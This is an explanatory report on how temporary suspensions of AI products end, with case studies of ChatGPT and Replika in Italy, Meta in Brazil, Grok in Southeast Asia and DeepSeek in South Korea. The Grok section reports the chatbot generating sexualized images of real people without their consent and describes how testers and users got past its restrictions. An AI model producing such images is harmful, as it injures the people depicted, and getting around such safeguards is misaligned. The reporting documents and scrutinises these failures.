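# How temporary AI suspensions end: demanded remedies and conditions for lifting

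## What a temporary suspension consists of

A temporary suspension of artificial intelligence (AI) is an order or decision that stops an AI product, use or activity and that its issuer describes as temporary. Since 2020, regulators, legislatures and companies have suspended chatbots, facial recognition for the police, driverless taxis and the training of new models. Some suspensions ended within weeks, after the company made the changes a regulator had demanded. Others outlasted their stated term, or ended without anyone explaining why the original danger no longer mattered.

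A suspension can come from several kinds of law or from a company acting alone. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data, which is enough to take a chatbot offline. Export controls restrict who may have access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic, which withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. A few AI statutes expressly provide for suspension. Vietnam's, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require the temporary suspension of a system after a serious incident. Companies also make binding commitments of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Meta's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical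 risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies when operation may resume.

### Why the question matters now

That gap drew little attention until people inside the leading companies began to ask for ways to slow their own work. They are concerned about *frontier* models, the most capable at a given time. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) described these as large-scale systems that take AI to new levels of sophistication and may have dangerous capabilities. On July 28, 2026, employees of these companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and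 Meta*, and the number of signatures later reached 1,386. Among the signatories are Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the frontier, but they did not ask for a pause. They noted that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem.

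On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability. Within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The four therefore backed a slowdown, not a suspension. Others do propose a *frontier pause*, a halt to training or deploying the most capable models. Under Plan A of the AI Futures Project, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. The standing objection to slowing down is that it lets rivals catch up, as the former Trump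 official David Sacks and others argued in September. A government with that worry will want to know how a pause would end before agreeing to one. Yet Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that proposals to limit AI development have concentrated on the restrictions and given little attention to how they would end.

### Suspension, moratorium and permanent ban

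A suspension may apply to a single company's product, as when a regulator orders one chatbot offline. A suspension that covers a whole kind of activity, no matter who carries it out, is a *moratorium*, such as a city's one-year halt on all police use of facial recognition. A *permanent ban* differs from both because its declared purpose is to end the activity permanently, although a later legislature can always repeal it.

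These borders are less clear in practice than on paper, because a declared purpose is easy to change. One example of a ban with a review date is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists questions the proposal leaves open, including which developments would justify ending the moratorium early and which would justify extending it. Until someone settles those questions, people can still dispute whether the moratorium should end in 2050, and it could as easily become permanent as end.

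A suspension can be temporary without an end date if there is another way for it to end. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without setting a date for its return, yet few would call that a ban. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, once it had specified the corrective actions that each aircraft needed before flying again.

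Treaties also blur the line between temporary and permanent restrictions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was of unlimited duration, and it bound the United States for thirty years, until the government withdrew. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty had a term of fifteen years, which the parties could extend by five. In the eight arms-control and environmental regimes that Finke surveyed, the terms mostly concern a state that wants to leave before the goal is met, and none sets particular criteria for ending the whole agreement. An unlimited term is therefore little guide to how long a restriction will last, and a fixed term does not mean the problem will be solved by the time the term expires.

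A halt can also be eased gradually. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short domestic pause from a stable long-term moratorium, under which the set of permitted AI activities would grow as understanding of the systems improved. For agreements that cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, Finke uses *relaxation condition* for whatever must be true before states raise the cap, and *termination condition* for what ends the agreement. If the cap rises high enough, it stops restricting anyone, even if no government announces that the halt is over.

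In practice, a halt is temporary if it has an end date or a condition for lifting it. Without either, it is hard to tell from a ban, whatever its title.

### The parts of a suspension

Perez draws a sequence from aircraft groundings: detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return. An AI suspension has much the same elements, and it helps to distinguish seven: trigger, scope, demanded remedy, lifting condition, verifier, expiry date and default.

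Suppose a company runs a tutoring chatbot for schools. In March a newspaper reports that some pupils can read other pupils' conversations, and the national data protection authority confirms it. The confirmed leak is the *trigger*, the event or finding that sets off the suspension. The authority orders the company to stop serving users under sixteen in that country, which is the suspension's *scope*; adults can go on using the product. The *demanded remedy* is that the company repair the fault, delete the exposed conversations and inform the parents. The *lifting condition* is that an outside laboratory tests the repaired system for thirty days and finds no leak. The authority is the *verifier*, because it reads the laboratory's report and decides whether it is good enough. The order's *expiry date* is September 30, and its *default*, meaning what happens if nobody does anything before then,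 is that the order ends.

Real suspension orders are seldom this complete, and each part can have its own problems. The event that triggers a suspension may not reveal the cause of the harm. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before the cause had been found, so it still had to be established what needed fixing. An authority that acts this early may have good reason to stop a product without yet knowing what remedy to demand.

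A suspension can be challenged for being too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A moratorium is more open to this objection than a suspension of one product, because it also stops people who have done nothing wrong.

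Demanded remedy and lifting condition are easy to confuse because a single list often serves as both. The remedy is what the company does, and the condition is what must be true afterwards. In the tutoring case, the company could repair the fault, delete the data and write to every parent, and the laboratory might still find a leak in the fourth week. If the authority had made those three tasks the lifting condition, the product would be back in schools by then. One reason to choose this weaker condition anyway is that it is easier to verify. Finke points out that a condition should track the real level of risk and leave no doubt about whether it has been met, and that these two aims generally conflict. Anyone can check that letters went out to parents, but a company and a regulator may disagree in good faith about whether children's conversations are now safe.

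Because of such disagreements, it matters who verifies that the problem has been fixed. Perez finds that AI rules often let the regulated party decide whether it has crossed the threshold for stopping. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, for instance, the company determines whether its model's risks are acceptable. If the same arrangement applied to lifting a suspension, the company could decide for itself that it had fixed the problem.

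The expiry date and the default determine what happens to a suspension if nobody acts. Some laws limit the duration in advance. Under the GDPR, for example, urgent provisional measures may last no longer than three months. If the tutoring order expires on September 30 and the authority forgets to renew it, the company can resume service even if it hasn't fixed the leak. If the order instead runs until further notice, a repaired product stays out of schools until the authority remembers to lift it. The default therefore decides which side must act and which side benefits from delay. For emergency orders, Perez recommends a short term that the authority can renew only by showing again that the suspension is necessary. Perez also recommends that the order state its reasons, set conditions for resumption and name who certifies that they are met. Some engineers would build a far stricter default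 into hardware, with AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization.

Legislators still propose open-ended suspensions. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a system after a defined incident. The company could petition for reconsideration and would get a decision within five days. But Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resumption.

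### Four endings

By the autumn the tutoring case could have come out in four ways.

In *lifting after remedies*, the laboratory finds no leak, the authority accepts the report and the chatbot returns to schools. The best-known example is Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, which the Italian authority lifted after OpenAI had met a list of demands. In *indefinite extension*, the authority is not satisfied when September arrives and renews the order without a new end date. Amazon similarly made its own one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition open-ended. In a *quiet reversal*, the order expires on September 30 and pupils log in again on October 1, although the laboratory never ran its test. Amending the rule or changing how officials apply it can have the same effect. In *market exit*, the company decides that one country's schools are not worth the cost of the repair and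 closes the service there.

These outcomes differ first in whether the product or activity is back. If it is, the suspension ended in a lifting if someone with the power to decide found that the reason for the halt had gone. Otherwise it ended in a quiet reversal, even if the danger had in fact passed. The same test applies to a suspension with an expiry date, because an authority can make its finding on the last day of the term as well as on any other. If the product is still off the market and the company is trying to satisfy the authority, or waiting for it to decide, the company faces an extension. A company that has given up the market instead of complying has made an exit, and the order may stay in force for years even though there is no longer any activity for it to stop.

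Some cases are hard to classify under this test. Regulators sometimes accept an *undertaking*, a company's promise of future steps, rather than requiring completed ones. It seems right to count this as a lifting, since the authority has openly judged that the promise deals with the problem, but that judgement is a forecast and could prove wrong once the product is back. When the district court blocked the drilling moratorium, it did not find that deepwater drilling had become safe, so the result resembled a quiet reversal in that respect, although it was public. The block did not last, because the Interior Department withdrew the blocked moratorium and issued a second to the same effect. One suspension can also have two endings, for example when an authority extends an order indefinitely and then, years later, stops enforcing it.

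If the original order has no end date, it is harder to say when an extension begins. An aircraft grounding that lasts twenty months because the repair takes twenty months has not outlived its purpose. Stalled work towards lifting the suspension is a better sign of an indefinite extension than its length. Work has stalled if the suspension continues after the company has done what the authority asked, or if the authority has asked for nothing. This test is weakest for pauses that companies impose on their own training runs, because the company verifies its own compliance and outsiders may learn of the pause only after it ends.

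## Lifting after listed remedies

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is a well-documented case of a suspension lifted after remedies, because the Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), published its demands and later described in detail how OpenAI had responded. Brazil's 2024 order against Meta and Italy's order against the chatbot Replika were similar. In all three cases, the regulator lifted the suspension while the main legal question was still open.

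### ChatGPT in Italy

The case began on March 20, 2023, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The fault could also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. OpenAI fixed it the same day. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the leak in the press, and soon became concerned about four other problems, none of which had caused the leak. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that eventually fined OpenAI, describes them. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT also gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over thirteen.

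On March 30 the Garante's president used an urgency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the board ratified the order nine days later. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect on receipt and gave OpenAI twenty days to reply, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy in response. The Garante had not yet listed specific remedies. The stop would last until OpenAI complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), and a company cannot easily tell when it has met such a broad condition.

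OpenAI offered a meeting on April 3, and its executives spoke to the Garante's board by video on April 5. In letters of April 6 and 7, the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), a narrower order issued twelve days after the first, set out nine measures in response.

| | What the Garante demanded | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI reported |
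|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data and what rights they have | April 30 | A privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| 2 | Give people, including non-users, a tool to object to training on data obtained from third parties | April 30 | An online form for objection and erasure |
| 3 | Give people a tool to correct false information about them or, if correction is technically impossible, to have it erased | April 30 | Research on correction continuing; requests by email or the same form |
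| 4 | Show the notice before registration, and to existing users on their first return | April 30 | Links on the home, login and registration pages; a window for existing users |
| 5 | Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | April 30 | Legitimate interest |
| 6 | If it chooses legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | April 30 | An opt-out form |
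| 7 | Ask all users in Italy their age and exclude minors on the basis of the answer | April 30 | Under-13s excluded; ages 13 to 17 admitted if they declare a parent's consent |
| 8 | Submit a plan for real age verification, and start carrying it out by September 30 | May 31 | Several options on May 31; a contractor chosen by September 29 |
| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | May 15 | A newspaper interview, newspaper notices, a web page and a planned video |

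The suspension would end as soon as OpenAI had carried out the first seven measures, so these were both the remedies demanded and the conditions for lifting. The Garante postponed the last two until ChatGPT was back. On April 28, two days before the deadline, OpenAI wrote that it had complied with the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, after 29 days. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had committed to making its privacy policy and opt-out form more visible and had added a form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training.

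OpenAI's changes were looser than the list required in two places. It did not yet have a reliable way to correct false statements about people, and offered a channel for requests while it kept looking for one. It also admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed, whereas measure 7 asked for an age gate that excluded minors. The list was not quite consistent here, since measure 8 would later admit teenagers with parental consent. The Garante does not seem to have objected, and it later counted the age gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine. OpenAI's letter and the reopening have the same date, so there was little time to test the changes unless the two sides had worked through them beforehand.

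### What happened to the deferred measures

OpenAI and the Garante soon disagreed over the information campaign. On May 15 the company reported that *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and that it had bought space in two newspapers. It said it was also preparing an educational video that it hoped to release through the Garante's channels. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it in advance. OpenAI then offered messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante said the planned newspaper and television work was below expectations and unlikely to reach the intended public, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

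Age verification went better, though slowly. At the end of May OpenAI submitted several possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and age estimation by AI, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed standard. The Garante told it to choose one by September. OpenAI hired Yoti, a company that checks ages and passes on only the result. After a short trial, Italian users could verify their age with a selfie from which software estimates it, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card. OpenAI chose Yoti five months after the service reopened, and during that time children needed only to give a false date of birth to get access.

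When the Garante published the list, it reserved the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the measures badly. It did not use that power over the campaign. Instead, the failure became one of the charges in a sanctions case that took another year and a half, while ChatGPT stayed available. OpenAI therefore risked a fine, but no longer the loss of the Italian market, if it failed to carry out measures that it could complete after reopening.

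### The legal basis for training

Measure 5 did not settle the largest question. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as consent or the performance of a contract with the person. Another basis, *legitimate interest*, lets the company process data without asking permission, as long as the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own interests. Those people can object afterwards. This basis matters a great deal to a company that trains models on text from the open web, because it has no practical way to ask everyone mentioned there for permission.

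The Garante ruled out contract as a legal basis but let OpenAI choose between the other two. It kept the power to review that choice, according to its press release, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). Measure 5 also covered only the data of ChatGPT's users. For everyone else, the list required a notice, a way to object and a way to request correction or erasure, but did not name a legal basis. Yet OpenAI later told the Garante that more than 99% of the data for pre-training, the first stage of training a model, came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

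In January 2024 the Garante brought charges. Its main complaint about the legal basis was that OpenAI could not show it had chosen one before it began processing people's data. OpenAI had trained the underlying model and then released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but its data protection assessment was a draft from February 24, 2023, and its legitimate interest assessment was undated. OpenAI answered that it had launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, had not expected a major consumer service, and came under the GDPR only once people in the EU began to use it. The Garante replied that the law applies before a company processes anyone's data, whether or not the product succeeds.

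The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024, and announced on December 20. Of this, €9 million was for the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks together, €320,000 for not reporting the leak to the Garante, and €5.68 million for the inadequate campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. The finding that OpenAI had not documented a legal basis in time does not settle whether other companies can rely on legitimate interest for training.

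The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the finding, because the Garante lacked jurisdiction. Under the EU's one-stop shop, the authority of the member state where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognized it on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had brought its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case, because an authority must be competent when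 it adopts the final decision. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including the one about the legal basis.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga have criticized this outcome because the court never considered whether OpenAI had obeyed the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) describes a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is a fair description of the financial result, since the court annulled the penalty for the failed campaign along with the rest of the fine. It fits the legal result less well, because the court did not rule that OpenAI's training was lawful. OpenAI had also asked the court to review only the fine and the second campaign, not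 the 2023 suspension.

### Meta's AI training in Brazil

On July 2, 2024, Brazil's national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to immediately stop training its generative AI on information that users had made public. Meta had announced a privacy policy that allowed this training from June 26. The penalty for disobeying the order was 50,000 reais a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

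Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* follows the ANPD's reasoning through three decisions. In the first, the ANPD doubted that legitimate interest could cover the training, because photos and posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexual life, which Brazilian law protects more strictly, and because people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected this use. The ANPD also noted that Meta had told its European users about the change by email and in the app, while Brazilians could learn of it only from the company's privacy pages and then needed eight steps to reach the form for objecting. Meta had also not explained how training on children's data could be in the children's best interest.

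Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider, and on July 10 the ANPD refused. Meta had described safeguards but had not said when it would introduce them or shown that any were in effect. The ANPD gave it five more business days to present a work plan with a timetable. Unlike the Italian regulator, which listed the remedies itself, the ANPD identified the faults and left Meta to propose the remedies.

On August 30, after 59 days, the ANPD accepted the plan and lifted the suspension for adults. Meta had agreed to:

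- notify users by email and in the app at least thirty days before the new processing began;
- rewrite its privacy policy and banners to explain the training;
- offer users and non-users a form for objecting that took fewer clicks;
- replace identifying details with pseudonyms during the pre-training phase, and guard against attempts to identify people again.

Meta started sending the notices on September 3, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024). Because it had to give thirty days' notice, it could not begin the new training before October. Meta therefore had not yet carried out most of the plan when the ANPD accepted it, so this lifting relied more on an undertaking than the Italian one did. The ANPD had at least insisted on dates, and it lifted the suspension only in part, still barring Meta from training on the data of anyone under eighteen.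 Italy, by contrast, had let teenagers back on to ChatGPT before ChatGPT had a working age check.

The ANPD left open whether legitimate interest can justify AI training at all, and continued its inspection. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it was unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before the order, and what would happen to those data if it had.

### Replika in Italy

The Garante had suspended another chatbot eight weeks before ChatGPT. Replika, made by the US company Luka, acts as a user's friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka said it was for adults only, but registration required only a name, an email address and a gender. On February 2, 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing the risk that children would receive unsuitable and even sexually explicit replies. Luka blocked the service in Italy.

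Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes how the suspension ended. Luka asked for the order to be lifted on March 31 and again on April 26. By then it had introduced an age gate and a cooling-off period, meant to keep rejected children from trying again with another date of birth. In June it promised to disable sexual conversations for people in Italy. On June 22 the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka took six measures. By July 28, Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, add the cooling-off period and make data rights easy to exercise. Fifteen days before reopening, it also had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate content. On July 14 Luka wrote that it had complied with all six.

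Several of these demands were for things Luka had already offered. OpenAI's list also followed a meeting and two letters. A list that comes out of such talks is easier to comply with quickly, because the company knows roughly what it can deliver.

The Garante later tested the measures Luka had introduced for Replika and found that users could evade the age checks. By April 2025 a child could register with a false date of birth, then change it to the true one and keep the account. Users refused by the age gate could get around the 24-hour cooling-off period by browsing privately and entering a different email address, even an invented one. Luka had also promised software that would detect minors from their conversations, but it reacted only when users said outright that they were under eighteen. The company had fixed other faults, and its privacy policy now stated a legal basis for each use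 of data. But its letter reporting compliance had been poor evidence that the age checks worked, which was the most important issue in the original order.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million and gave it thirty days to make its age checks and privacy policy compliant, but did not reinstate the block (Garante privacy, *AI*, 2025). The decision covered Luka's conduct up to February 2023. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the model behind Replika. Luka's appeal was pending when the Garante published the decision.

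### An end to the urgency or to the harm

The Garante never said that meeting its list showed the harm had gone. In its press release of April 12, 2023, it promised to lift the ChatGPT order once OpenAI complied, "there being no longer the urgency underpinning the order", and added that the inquiry into possible violations would continue. The ANPD similarly found that Meta's plan removed the risk that had justified an emergency order, and left the lawfulness of the training to the inspection. On this reading, an urgent suspension protects people while the regulator investigates, and the regulator can lift it when it is safe to wait for the result. Such a decision is still a finding by the competent authority that the reason for the halt has gone, so these cases count as liftings rather than quiet reversals.

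A good practical argument for this approach is that Italians would have been without ChatGPT for nineteen months if the Garante had kept it offline until deciding the merits. OpenAI disputed the charges, and the court later took the case away from the Garante.

The approach works only if people know why the suspension was urgent. In a message to an Italian mailing list on April 2, 2023, quoted by Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the order against ChatGPT did not give the reasons for its extraordinary urgency. If he was right, nobody outside the Garante could check whether the urgency had passed. Most of the first seven measures on the list concern telling people about the training and letting them object, so the urgent problem was presumably that millions of people were supplying data without knowing it or being able to refuse. The new notices and forms told people about this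 use of their data and gave them a way to refuse it.

False statements about people are harder to fit into this account. They were among the Garante's four original concerns, yet in November 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's return, the Garante called the problem "tutt'altro che risolta" (far from resolved). Either inaccuracy was never urgent enough to justify a halt, or the Garante lifted the halt while an urgent problem continued. In May 2024, a European task force of data protection authorities had concluded that OpenAI should warn users how unreliable ChatGPT's answers could be, but that a warning does not release the company from its duty to keep personal data accurate. The Garante sent the accuracy question to the Irish data protection authority.

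The list also did little about data OpenAI had already used. People could ask for erasure, but none of the nine measures required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model built before anyone could object. If that training was unlawful, the harm was done before the suspension began, and new notices could not undo it.

According to the Rome judgment, the GDPR lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people in its territory. The final decision, however, normally belongs to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, and a company can create that establishment while a case is under way. A regulator may therefore have the power to suspend a chatbot and decide when it returns without ever having the power to rule on whether the company broke the law.

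## Lifting on promises or partial compliance

A regulator can inspect a completed remedy before it lifts a suspension. Most of Meta's work plan in Brazil instead consisted of undertakings, which are promises of future steps. A regulator that lifts a suspension based on an undertaking can only judge whether the promise is credible, and it learns later whether the company kept it.

A company may also report that it has already made the changes. This is not an undertaking, but a regulator that lifts a suspension without checking the report is still relying on the company's word. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 and restored it within about three weeks, based on a mix of promises and such reports. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek returned to South Korean app stores in April 2025, when the company had carried out some of the regulator's recommendations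 but the regulator could not yet confirm the rest.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which is built into his social media platform X. By early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualized images at just over three million, including images of men and children. On January 9, X limited image generation to paying users, but critics said this did little to solve the problem (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*).

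The next day, Indonesia became the first country whose government blocked Grok. Its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs used a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reported that Alexander Sabar, a senior official, said Grok had no effective safeguards to stop users from making pornography out of photographs of Indonesian residents.

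Malaysia blocked Grok on January 11. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) had sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8, demanding technical protection measures and effective supervision of content that might break Malaysian law. X's replies of January 7 and 9 dealt mainly with how users could report images. The MCMC objected that this did not address the risks in the tool's design, and said the block would last "until effective safeguards are implemented", according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). Two days later the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, described X's answers as pro forma and said that the MCMC might take legal action, Bernama (2026) reported. He added that the block applied only to Grok, not the rest of X.

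On January 14, while both blocks were in force, X announced new restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The Philippines still blocked Grok two days later. According to Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, all three governments said they would restore access only once X and xAI had shown that they complied with national law and had introduced stronger safeguards that worked before an image was made, rather than after someone complained.

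The Philippines was the first to lift its block, on January 21, after five days. Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI’s fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026) reported that the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) had already called the issue resolved around January 19, without saying what xAI had fixed. The DICT's cybercrime agency, the CICC, then announced that xAI had pledged to disable the image-manipulation features that could produce deepfakes and remove all pornography from the platform, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). The CICC's Renato Paraiso said that Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation".

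Two days later, the DICT credited xAI with measures that fell short of the pledge. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) mentions stricter moderation, tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's usage policy. Grok could still edit photographs under such limits, and the pledge would have ruled that out.

It is also unclear how closely anyone checked the changes. Paraiso said that the CICC had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, but the DICT based its conclusion on information from xAI, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Both articles mention a technical assessment by several agencies, but neither describes a test. The DICT promised to keep monitoring xAI, but it closed its investigation the day it lifted the block, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department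 of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction*.

Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, after twelve days. Representatives of X had met the MCMC and the communications ministry two days earlier, and X had then confirmed that the required measures were in place. The MCMC called this an "initial confirmation" and said it would keep monitoring and deal firmly with any violation, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The MCMC did not say what the measures were, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) pointed out. The public record shows no verification of X's compliance other than X's own.

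Indonesia waited longest. On January 26 the minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary committee that Grok would stay blocked while the government awaited "certainty of compliance", according to Bernama's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Six days later, on February 1, the ministry began restoring access on the strength of a letter to Hafid from X. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* lists what X offered:

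- stronger technical safeguards;
- restricted access to certain features;
- tighter internal policies and enforcement;
- procedures for responding to incidents.

The ministry would verify these measures after Grok's return, and it kept the power to block Grok again if it found violations. Sabar called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". Indonesia was more candid here than its neighbours, since it did not claim that the problem was solved. The case is a borderline lifting because the ministry openly accepted X's commitments as enough to restore access but put off deciding whether Grok was now safe.

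### Tests of Grok's safeguards

There was evidence against the new safeguards before any of the three governments lifted its block. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on January 19, five days after X announced its restrictions, and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Users could get around the restrictions by going to Grok's own website or using its image generator, Grok Imagine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). Grok did refuse the single prompt that Euronews tried on January 20.

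Reuters ran a more systematic test, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and sometimes that they were shy or had been victims of abuse. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28. Reuters could not tell whether the fall reflected a change to the system or chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so such a safeguard was technically possible.

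By the second round of tests, the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, and Indonesia did so four days later. The results do not show that X broke its promises to these countries. X had said it would apply further restrictions in places where such images were illegal, but it did not name those places, and Reuters did not test Grok from Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualized images as before. The restrictions had probably reduced the most visible harm, but users could still make such images in private.

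In June 2026, WIRED still found explicit images of famous women among the public creations on Grok Imagine. xAI removed those images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. It is unclear whether any of the three governments acted again. The Malaysian regulator and the CICC did not answer Reuters' requests for comment.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

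DeepSeek released its app in South Korea in January 2025, and the country's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), soon began investigating. The company appointed legal representatives there and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. From February 15, people in South Korea could no longer download the app, but they could still use the chatbot's web version. The PIPC said the service would resume once DeepSeek had made improvements in line with the law, Reuters reported.

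Accounts differ on who decided on the suspension. MLex's *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* calls it self-imposed, while The Express Tribune (2025) wrote that the PIPC had halted the downloads. Both can be true if DeepSeek agreed to a halt that the PIPC wanted.

The PIPC reported on April 24 that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. It had sent their prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek had also given users no way to refuse the use of their prompts for training. It claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but did not check ages, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

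By the time these findings appeared, DeepSeek had corrected several faults. It added an opt-out from training on March 17, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, and had published a privacy policy in Korean by March 28, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices*. It introduced age checks during the inspection and told the PIPC that it had stopped sending prompts to Volcano on April 10.

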